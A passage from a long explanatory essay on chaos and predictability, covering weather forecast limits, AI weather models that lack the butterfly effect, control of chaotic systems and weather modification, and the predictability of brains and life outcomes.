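In the last column, each halving adds the same amount, as in the horizon formula. The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum, with a slope close to 3 for its largest weather systems and the shallower slope only below about 400 km. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model was that he stressed results for a slope of 5/3 and applied that slope to the largest systems as well. Correcting this lengthens the horizon but leaves it finite, because there are only four doublings between 400 km and 6,400 km, each adding about the same time, and below 400 km the times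 shrink as before.

The series also ends at the smallest eddies. Viscosity, the internal friction of the air, smooths out any eddy smaller than a fraction of a millimetre, and below that size errors grow at a single rate, as the horizon formula assumes. A forecaster could therefore, in principle, lengthen the forecast by measuring more precisely. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for calculating the gain. In a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre wide, the smallest eddies turn over in about three thousandths of a second. Shrinking an error already too small to show up in those eddies by another factor of a thousand would lengthen the forecast by a fiftieth of a second. To forecast the kilometre-wide eddies in this way for a single turnover, about 100 seconds, the forecaster would have to know the wind to roughly one part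 in 10^13,700.

### Noise from molecules

Air consists of molecules in random motion, so nobody can define its velocity as a fluid beyond a certain precision, let alone measure it. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked whether this thermal noise alone could set off errors that grow to the largest scales. They used values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the noise is so weak that researchers normally leave it out of the equations.

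Bandak and colleagues could not simulate such a flow in full, because its Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is, is about 200 million, and the best simulations that included thermal noise had reached about 500. They used a shell model instead, which has a single velocity for all the eddies of a given size. Each size is half the one before, and neighbouring sizes exchange energy. They ran the model many times from exactly the same state with different random noise.

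The runs first diverged in the smallest eddies, and the differences then spread to larger ones. However weak the noise was, it randomised any eddy larger than about 10 cm in about 3.4 times the eddy's turnover time. By this formula, an eddy of 10 cm stays predictable for about two seconds and one of a kilometre for about 17 minutes. The probabilities of the different outcomes were also the same for different kinds of noise, so a forecaster who couldn't predict what one of these eddies would do could still give correct odds.

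If this holds for real air, even a perfect measurement of the wind at every point would not extend the forecast beyond the horizon. The forecaster would need to follow individual molecules. But nobody has confirmed the result in the full equations, and a shell model represents only the sizes of motions, not their positions in space. When Valadão and colleagues imitated a butterfly in a shell model by disturbing only the motions small enough for viscosity to smooth out, the disturbance shrank before it grew. According to Palmer in 2024, no one knew whether a finite horizon was a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion.

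### How many days are left to gain

Lorenz's model also leaves out much of what makes weather. Among the missing processes, Durran and colleagues list deep convection, which produces thunderstorms, and baroclinic instability, through which temperature contrasts between north and south feed low-pressure systems. They instead tested the argument on thunderstorms simulated in a weather model with a 1 km grid. In each set of 20 runs, they varied the moisture near the ground very slightly, in patterns either 8 km or 128 km wide. After five hours, the width of the pattern no longer mattered. Reducing the variation to a fifth made the storms predictable for 50 minutes longer, but reducing it by another factor of five added only 20 minutes. Under the horizon formula, the two gains would have been equal.

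The same runs suggest that small disturbances, such as the proverbial butterfly's wingbeat, get too much blame for forecast errors. Errors in broad patterns spread quickly down to the smallest eddies and then back to larger scales, as if they had started in the eddies. Broad patterns also have faster winds, so a 10% error in systems 200 to 400 km wide is about as large as a 50% error in systems 2 to 4 km wide. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded from simulations of two winter storms that errors in the large-scale pattern may often be what limits a local forecast. Forecasters who want more accurate starting conditions should therefore begin with the large systems, which are easier to observe.

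None of this gives a limit in days for the real atmosphere. The familiar two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to 1966 work by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Better estimates come from running a modern physical model twice from slightly different states and treating one run as the true weather. A realistic initial difference gives the practical limit, which is how far ahead today's data and models can forecast. A tiny initial difference gives the intrinsic limit, which is how far ahead forecasts could reach if the data and models were nearly perfect.

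In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used leading European and American models to put the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about 10 days. They found that starting errors ten times smaller would add up to five more days. In *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* (2022), Selz, Riemer and Craig cut the starting errors in 12 cases to as little as 0.1% of their present size. This gained four to five days, but a 90% cut achieved nearly all of that. Under the horizon formula, a thousandfold reduction should gain three times as much as a tenfold one, whereas the butterfly effect implies the small extra gain they found.

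Other estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite similar experiments with models fine enough to simulate large storm clouds, in which errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. All these figures come from models that approximate the smallest eddies, so the true limit could differ by some days. They are also averages, and some situations are easier to forecast than others. To estimate how predictable a situation is, forecasters run an ensemble, often of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and see how quickly the forecasts diverge.

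Broad weather patterns can be predicted further ahead than daily details. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describes a 2013 forecasting system that predicted the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that travels around the tropics, about 27 days ahead. A separate seasonal system, in use since November 2011, could predict, months ahead, the monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. These forecasts are consistent with a two-week limit for daily details because they concern averages over large areas or long periods, and the ocean changes slowly.

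### A 30-day forecast made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim recently challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model built by Google DeepMind. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state, without using equations of motion. It learned to do this from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. Because it is a neural network, a program can calculate how changing any input number would alter the error of a later forecast.

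Vonich and Hakim used this to improve the starting state. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that had followed, adjusted the start slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times, first over two days and then over longer periods. They did this for 732 starts, two for each day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starts, they continued the adjustment out to 32 days. A forecast is usually considered useful if the correlation between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal normal is above 0.6. These forecasts stayed above that threshold until day 27.5, and were measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33. The corrections were about as large as the errors that normally remain in a measured starting state.

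But the adjusted starts contain information from the future. With that kind of information, even the doubling map can reproduce coin tosses. If you toss a coin 30 times, write the results as binary digits after a point, and start the map from that number, it will give every toss in order, yet nobody could have found the number before the tosses. Vonich and Hakim had less freedom, because they adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match. GraphCast must therefore resemble the real atmosphere in many ways. Still, longer periods needed finer adjustments. Beyond 14 days, 32-bit numbers no longer had enough digits, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit ones.

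The version of GraphCast they used has a one-degree grid, about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the individual clouds that affected the weather during those 30 days. A starting state chosen in hindsight can include small distortions that push the forecast in the same direction as the clouds pushed the atmosphere. It can also compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the same 732 starts to Pangu-Weather, an AI model of a different design. If the new starts helped GraphCast only because they were closer to the truth, they should have helped Pangu-Weather about as much. Pangu-Weather's squared error fell by at most 21%, on day 4, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62%. In terms of typical error, those reductions are 11% and 38%. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two input states that GraphCast uses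 and has no input for vertical wind. Vonich and Hakim accept that the rest reflects corrections specific to GraphCast.

A November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), further weakens the original conclusion. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again in hindsight and separately for each of 36 dates. Over ten days, adjusting the starting state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting the model by 76%, and adjusting both by 80%. Changing as few as 1,536 of GraphCast's parameters, about 0.004%, reduced the error at day ten by 71%. A good match with past weather therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

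Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both AI models, and made all other corrections by adjusting GraphCast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. These starting conditions may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, though the two models could share faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit. A convincing test would use only observations made before the forecast begins, and they leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time.

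### AI models without the butterfly effect

Another reason not to use AI models to measure the intrinsic limit is that they can miss the fast early growth of very small errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig started pairs of forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The differences grew very fast at first in a physical model, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. A follow-up by Selz and Craig in 2026 found the same failure in AI models of very different designs, including some that produce a range of possible forecasts. These models are chaotic, because their paired forecasts drift apart exponentially, but the rate is the same however small the initial difference.

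Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models that produce such ranges and also concluded that the models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth. Their evidence is limited because all the forecasts began on one date and, in three of the models, the differences at a scale of 400 km were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth model, NeuralGCM, started with small differences at that scale, and the expected growth did not appear.

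Selz and Craig suspected that the training data was responsible. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, using a set of equations called Lorenz 96. In their version, eight slow variables represent large weather patterns and interact with 256 fast variables that represent small eddies. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design, some on only the slow variables and others on both slow and fast, with data taken at intervals of one, five or ten of the solver's time steps.

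Like AI weather models, the networks trained only on slow variables at long intervals forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. In these networks, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true equations. The networks trained on the full data reproduced the fast growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small eddies on the large patterns. Because it doesn't track each small eddy, it doesn't pick up the errors that come with them.

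Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that step forward by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour. Forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network alone but for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network alone, and very small differences grew much faster with the 1-hour network. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 test, where they could add the fast variables while keeping the time step the same. The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run can add an error. It also produced more fine detail than the real data contain, and they do not claim that its error growth is the true butterfly effect.

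Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it could reconstruct the past for 6.5 days, while the forward version could forecast 9.1 days ahead. Physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction smooths out small differences as time runs forward and so magnifies them explosively in reverse. Because the data are coarse, the networks seem to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one in which much less information is lost as time passes.

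Researchers disagree about whether the theory or the models need revising. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that the theory does. If small errors affect large weather patterns only weakly, the lack of a butterfly effect in the models is not a defect, and the atmosphere may be predictable for a month. Palmer takes the opposite view, that AI systems lack the physics of the butterfly effect because it is absent from their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the models' lack of the effect an advantage for forecasting large patterns some days ahead but a defect for studying the limits of prediction.

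Palmer is right that these models can't be used to test whether small eddies matter, since a network trained without them will show them having little effect even if they do matter. Today's forecasting records can't settle the question either, because errors in the starting conditions are large enough to spoil a forecast before the butterfly effect has much influence. The 2022 experiments suggest that the butterfly effect becomes the main obstacle only once those errors have fallen by about 90%. Until then, a model without the effect can forecast as well as one with it, or better, but given an almost perfect start it would greatly understate the uncertainty in its forecasts. The theory of a finite limit has better support for now, because the physical models, the simulated thunderstorms and the shell models all point to one, although the exact number of days remains uncertain.

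According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate held that forecasting from data alone would require about 10^30 years of weather records, but AI models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would find the most similar past day and predict whatever followed it, as in Zhang and Gilpin's test on simpler systems. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes, and they can apply what they learned in one region to another. Better reasoning about existing data therefore achieved something that many experts had thought impossible. This improvement came within the practical limit, where better models and more accurate starting conditions can still improve forecasts, and it did not show that the intrinsic limit was wrong.

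### Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

Hurricane forecasts have improved in a useful way without anyone overcoming chaos. Google DeepMind made an AI hurricane model public in June 2025, and by the 2026 season AI had made hurricane forecasts more accurate. Hurricanes are steered by large-scale winds, which are what AI models predict best. A better forecast of a storm's path gives a city more time to evacuate.

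AI models do worse when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with ECMWF's physical model on record heat, cold and wind. The physical model was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

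In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on data without any hurricanes of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. These versions forecast ordinary weather as well as the model trained on the full data, but they could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 ones. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, because its training data included strong storms from other basins. An AI model can therefore predict an event that is new to one region if something similar has happened in another. It has no such examples for a storm stronger than any in its data, whereas a physical model can still calculate the storm from the laws of motion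 and heat.

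## Can an agent steer what it cannot predict?

A forecaster only watches, but most agents can also act, and they usually care more about results than about forecasts. Heninger's pinball essay was about acting as well as predicting. It set out to show that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent, and its argument has three steps:

1. Chaos magnifies small errors, so nobody can predict where the ball will be after about a dozen bounces between the disks.
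2. A player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.
3. So chaos puts a ceiling on the player's skill, and more intelligence won't raise it.

Apart from the exact number of bounces, the first step is sound. Critics attacked the second.

### Playing where the ball is predictable

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and AI, replied that pinball refutes Heninger's argument. Experts hold the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. According to Gwern, the best players can go for days without losing a ball and are limited by fatigue rather than by chaos. For each shot, the player has to predict the ball's path for only a second or two, and errors hardly grow along that path.

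Heninger had already described this style of play at the end of the essay, and concluded that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table and practising where the ball is more predictable. The two agree about what experts do, but Heninger counts the need to avoid the disks as a limit that chaos imposes, while Gwern answers that it doesn't cap skill, because scores remain almost unbounded. Gwern is right about pinball, because players compete for points and Heninger never connects the number of predictable bounces to points scored. If the ball were predictable for 22 bounces instead of 12, an expert's score would be about the same.

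Gwern also argued more generally that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Fairly simple control systems hold it in place by measuring and correcting so quickly that it cannot stray far. A pinball player who only wanted a high score could change the machine, for example by steering the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the scoreboard.

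Other critics said that Heninger's argument proves too much. If chaos is common and plans need predictions, then humans shouldn't be able to achieve much by planning either, yet people have travelled to the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica. They managed this by relying on the predictable parts of the world and protecting themselves from the rest. A heated building works whatever the weather. The argument can apply to a superintelligence but not to humans only if humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. This doesn't follow from chaos theory, and the recent success of AI weather models with old data is some evidence against it.

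Heninger and Johnson wrote that many tasks leave ample room above human ability. A narrower claim holds despite the criticism: an agent that must act once and then leave a chaotic process alone can't choose the outcome beyond the forecast horizon, and extra intelligence helps it only a little. One such task is launching a ball so that it hits a particular disk on the thirtieth bounce. The claim doesn't cover keeping a ball in play, because the player can act again after every shot.

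### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with small, well-timed changes. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are motions that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so a system that comes close to one soon drifts away.

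Under the doubling map, a number that starts at exactly 1/3 moves to 2/3, then back to 1/3, and so on forever, but one that starts at 0.334 leaves this orbit within ten doublings. Suppose someone measures the number before each doubling, with an error of at most 0.0005, and subtracts the difference between the measurement and the orbit. This correction brings the number to within 0.0005 of the orbit, the doubling takes it to within 0.001, and the next correction brings it back. No correction is larger than 0.0015, and the number stays near the orbit for as long as the corrections continue. A forecast from one equally accurate measurement lasts about ten doublings.

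Ott and colleagues' method can do this for a system whose equations nobody knows:

1. Record the system as it runs, noting its state each time it passes a chosen point in its cycle.
2. Search the record for states that nearly repeat after one pass, or after a few. These reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the orbit on which the system performs best.
3. Measure how nearby states move. They approach the orbit along some directions and leave it along others. Also measure how far the orbit moves when an adjustable setting, such as a valve or a voltage, changes slightly.
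4. Wait. The system wanders through all its usual states, so it will eventually come close to the chosen orbit without help.
5. Change the setting just enough that the next pass puts the state on a direction along which it approaches the orbit.
6. Repeat the correction at later passes, because noise and small errors keep pushing the system away.

Weaker nudges mean a longer wait for the system to come close enough to the orbit to be controlled. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, starting from 128 random states for each size of nudge. The waiting times roughly followed their formula, which implies that the wait is about 15 times as long when the nudges are a tenth as large. Noise can also knock the system off the orbit, and the method is useless if the controller has to wait for it to return too often.

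According to Ott's (2006) encyclopedia article, also called *Controlling Chaos*, experimenters have since used the method on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. William Ditto and colleagues, for instance, held a chaotic mechanical system near either of two orbits and switched between them at will, without having equations for the system. Ott also explains that, under suitable conditions, the average output of a chaotic chemical reactor is a weighted average of the outputs it would have on its unstable orbits. Some of those orbits must therefore have a higher output than the chaotic motion's average, and small movements of a valve can keep the reactor on one of them. A steadily running reactor would need a large alteration to improve as much. But the method only selects among motions that the system already has. Holding the reactor in some other state could take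 large and constant corrections.

Small pushes can also send a chaotic system to a distant target. In 1982 NASA scientists began planning to meet the comet Giacobini–Zinner, expected in mid-1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but ISEE-3, a spacecraft from an earlier mission, was still in space with a little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon makes a spacecraft's motion chaotic, so a short engine burn can greatly change its later path. Robert Farquhar and colleagues found a complicated route that the remaining fuel allowed, ending with a pass very close to the Moon that slung the craft out of the Earth–Moon system. In 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to encounter a comet.

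This kind of steering still needs prediction, because an error in the estimated state grows as fast as the effect of a push. In Lorenz's convection model, moving the state by 10 units takes a push of about 0.1 if it comes 5 time units in advance, and only about 0.001 if it comes 10 time units in advance. But an error the size of the push would grow just as large in the same time. An earlier push can therefore be smaller, but its result is less accurate. Mission controllers can recover the accuracy by tracking the spacecraft and making further small corrections.

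### How much a controller has to measure

Control engineers have proved how much measurement this takes. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, established versions of the result, known as the data-rate theorem, in the early 2000s. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Near any one orbit, a chaotic system behaves approximately like this. In each independent direction, every step multiplies a deviation by a fixed growth factor *a*. To keep the deviations bounded, the controller must receive, on average, a number of bits per step *R* that satisfies

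*R* > log₂|*a*₁| + log₂|*a*₂| + …

The sum includes only the growth factors larger than 1 in size, because deviations in the other directions don't grow. If the bits arrive without errors or delays, any rate above this minimum is enough.

The pinball table shows where the formula comes from. In Heninger's simplified game, each bounce multiplies an error by at least 5. If a player knows the ball's position to within an interval 0.1 mm wide, the interval is at least 0.5 mm wide after the next bounce. Pushing the ball moves the interval but doesn't narrow it, and only a new measurement can. A measurement of *R* bits distinguishes at most 2^*R* cases, so at best it shows which of 2^*R* equal parts of the interval contains the ball. To offset a fivefold growth, 2^*R* must be at least 5, so the player needs at least log₂(5), or about 2.32, bits per bounce.

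| Bits received per bounce | Change in the interval's width per bounce | Bounces until 0.1 mm grows to 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 5 | about 3 |
| 1 | × 2.5 | about 6 |
| 2 | × 1.25 | about 24 |
| 3 | × 0.625 | never |

A cleverer player can't do better than this minimum. The calculation already assumes that the player knows the laws exactly, computes instantly and can push the ball anywhere. The player still lacks information about the ball's actual position, which each bounce makes less certain.

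The minimum is strict but low. A ball that moves at one metre per second between disks 5 cm apart bounces at most 20 times a second, so the player needs about 46 bits per second, while an ordinary video camera delivers millions. A camera that resolves a bit less than a tenth of a millimetre would be precise enough to control the ball indefinitely, whereas a forecaster who knew the launch position to within an atom's width would lose track of it after about 12 bounces. This supports Gwern's claim that fast feedback can replace long forecasts. For a real ball the minimum would be higher, since many bounces magnify errors more than fivefold. The player would also need a way to push the ball while it is among the disks, because the flippers don't reach them.

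An agent can do without measurements if it removes the instability. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright without any sensor. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so no growth factor is above 1 and the theorem's minimum is zero. A pinball player does something similar by trapping the ball on a flipper. Greater intelligence may well help an agent find such tricks and work out which measurements matter most.

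### Steering the weather

The atmosphere is a much harder case, because it has a vast number of unstable directions and people can measure and push only a few of them. Those who expect control to succeed where prediction fails often quote a line misattributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* attributes the words to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing a talk that von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950. The Wikiquote entry *John von Neumann* reproduces the passage from Dyson's 1988 book. In that passage, computers find where unstable weather begins, and a few aeroplanes with smoke generators fly there and push the weather in the desired direction, so that no rain falls on the Fourth of July picnic.

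Von Neumann's own published writing was more cautious about control without prediction. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he discussed changing the climate by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice, and said that the main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail. He expected science to overcome this soon. In the same essay, he anticipated the idea behind the data-rate theorem, writing that "improvements in control are really improvements in communicating information".

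Dyson later argued that the plan fails because a small push usually moves chaotic weather into another equally unpredictable motion. That is a good objection to a single push, but Ott and colleagues showed that repeated measurement and correction can overcome it in much simpler systems. The difficulty with weather is measuring and correcting on a large enough scale.

Early attempts to control the weather had little to do with chaos. AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes* describes three decades of projects after 1945, including rainmaking by American entrepreneurs, Soviet plans to re-engineer whole regions, and secret military studies of "climatological warfare". Most of the grander projects had ended by the mid-1970s. In September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and another then measured weaker winds nearby. The American government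 followed with Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1981 but never confirmed that seeding reliably weakens hurricanes.

In *Controlling the Global Weather* (2002), the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using chaos to control the weather by calculating a series of small, precise disturbances that would grow until they moved the atmosphere onto a better course. Researchers usually tested such ideas by running a weather model with and without an intervention and comparing the results. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) points out that the run without an intervention serves as a perfect forecast of what would have happened, often for longer than anyone could really predict. The comparison therefore can't show that a real controller, which would have no such forecast, could find the right disturbance in time.

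Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a fairer test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. One run of Lorenz's convection model stands in for nature, and the controller receives only noisy measurements of it. The model's state circles in one of two regions, which look like the wings of a butterfly, and crosses between them at irregular times. The controller tries to keep the state in one wing. After each measurement, it makes three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the state. If any forecast crosses over, the controller compares it with one that doesn't and uses the difference to choose which way to nudge the state. It then adds a tiny nudge at each time step until the next measurement.

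The controller succeeded in 39 of 40 trials with nudges of 0.05 units, less than a tenth of the distance the state moves in one step. Each trial lasted 80 units of the model's time. By the horizon formula, the controller's typical state error of 0.32 would ruin a forecast after about 4 time units, so it controlled the system for about 20 times longer than it could have predicted it. Random nudges didn't work, and when the controller's nudges were increased to 0.5 units, only 21 trials succeeded. The controller also rarely succeeded if its forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits of a wing.

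*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) extended this to a larger toy model of the atmosphere, using small nudges to avoid extreme values even though the controller could observe only part of the model. Yohei Sawada's *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that smaller nudges were enough when the controller looked further ahead, because each nudge had longer to grow.

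Sawada and colleagues then tried the approach on a simulated tropical cyclone, in a weather model with a 5 km grid. The controller made 100 forecasts every hour for three days and could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. It chose patches about 250 km from the storm's centre, usually near strong thunderstorms. Drying these patches weakened the tall clouds around the eye, so they released less heat and the winds dropped. This worked in five of the six versions of the experiment and failed only in the one with the tightest limit on patch size.

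The patches could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, about a hundredth of the area required in an earlier study of ocean cooling, but drying them would still take enormous effort. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. A real controller would have to do this under a cyclone, in a new place every hour. The simulated controller also had advantages that no real one would have. Its forecasts had no model error because they used the same model as the simulated storm, and it received accurate wind, temperature and humidity readings from every second grid point. Sawada and colleagues tested a single storm and say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. The experiment is best read as a way to find where a small intervention would have the most effect.

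Even if engineers could make the interventions, it would be hard to tell whether they had worked, because there is no untouched copy of the atmosphere for comparison. Forecasters can estimate what a storm would have done without the intervention, but only up to the forecast horizon, and hurricanes often strengthen and weaken on their own. The interventions made furthest ahead are the smallest, and their effects are the hardest to check.

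The alternative is to treat randomly chosen storms and compare their average change in wind speed with that of untreated storms. Suppose that an intervention cuts the wind speed by 10%, while natural changes over the same period typically amount to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 63 treated storms and 63 untreated ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Atlantic has about seven hurricanes a year on average, so the trial would take about 18 years, and a smarter analyst could shorten it only by explaining more of the natural variation. A town hit by a treated storm could also blame the people who treated it, and they might be unable to prove that they hadn't sent it there.

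Gwern suggests that if a storm is too hard to steer, a government can instead reduce the damage by gradually changing the taxes and insurance subsidies that encourage people to build houses on exposed coasts. That policy requires only long-run statistics of where hurricanes strike, not a forecast of any particular hurricane.

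## How far ahead can people and societies be predicted?

Changing the taxes and subsidies on coastal building only works if a government can predict how homeowners will respond, at least on average. Forecasts about people often fail, and Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain is part of the reason. But a system can be unpredictable without being chaotic. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and keeps a running total, adding one for each head and subtracting one for each tail. Nobody can predict the total a thousand tosses ahead. Yet if a forecaster misreads the starting total by one, that mistake shifts the forecast by only one, because nothing magnifies it. The uncertainty comes from tosses that haven't happened yet, so measuring the present more precisely doesn't help.

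Researchers usually test for chaos by running a system's equations twice from nearly the same state, but they have no agreed equations for a society. They can also search a long record for moments when the system nearly repeated itself and measure how fast the histories that followed diverged, but no country has ever returned to almost the same state. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) treats chaos in traffic and markets as plausible but hard to prove.

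Unlike clouds, people also react to forecasts. If a trusted analyst forecasts that a share will rise tomorrow, traders buy it today and the rise comes early. A forecast can sometimes still come true if it allows for these reactions. Suppose a traffic app announces that crossing a bridge will take *F* minutes, and drivers respond so that it takes 90 − *F*. If the app announces 60 minutes, the crossing takes 30, but if it announces 45, the crossing takes 45. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster could in principle allow for voters' reactions in the same way, as long as a small change in the forecast changes their behaviour only slightly. The forecaster would have to know how voters react, though, and that can change from one election to the next.

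### One extra spike

The best evidence of sensitivity to small changes comes from the brain. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of the rat brain that processes touch from the whiskers (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise*, 2010). They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons that receive its signals. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, whatever the whiskers are touching, and that these fluctuations carry no information.

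AI Impacts estimates that where neurons behave chaotically, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Any prediction of the exact pattern of neural spikes would therefore soon fail, and even the best physically possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original.

Behaviour may still be more predictable than individual spikes. London and colleagues concluded that a brain this noisy can't compute reliably with the timing of single spikes, and probably uses firing rates, meaning the number of spikes over a period. That is a reason to think most behaviour doesn't depend on any single spike. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network whose neurons carry stable information even though their spikes vary a great deal.

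However, a tiny change in the activity of a single neuron can sometimes affect behaviour. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can move a whisker, and stimulating one in the whisker-touch area has a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that when spikes were added to a single neuron in awake mice, where they started could be worked out from the activity of the surrounding network. These experiments don't show how often such a small difference changes a decision, or how soon.

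Irregular recordings from a real brain don't show whether the whole brain is chaotic, because the irregularity could come from chaos, noise or both. In the model network of *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, for example, the output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spikes look almost exactly like random ones.

AI Impacts suggests that beyond one Lyapunov time, a simulation of every neuron in a person's brain might predict that person's behavior less accurately than ordinary intuition does. It argues by analogy with the weather, where historical averages supposedly beat detailed models after that time. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the forecast horizon. Lorenz's estimate of error growth gives a Lyapunov time of about four days for large weather systems, but forecasts remain useful for about ten. A brain simulation with small enough model error could also give probabilities,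 as an ensemble forecast does.

### Grades, evictions and births

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well anyone can predict events in people's lives. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

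The score was

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

so a perfect forecaster would get 1 and someone who always guessed the average would get about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. In terms of typical error, they beat the average guess by about 11% and 3%. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse, and better than many of the entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

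*R*² makes rare events look especially hard to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, which makes the scores difficult to compare across outcomes. If half the families had a 10% risk of eviction and the other half 2%, a forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would get an *R*² of only about 0.03. A charity deciding whom to help would still find that fivefold difference in risk very useful.

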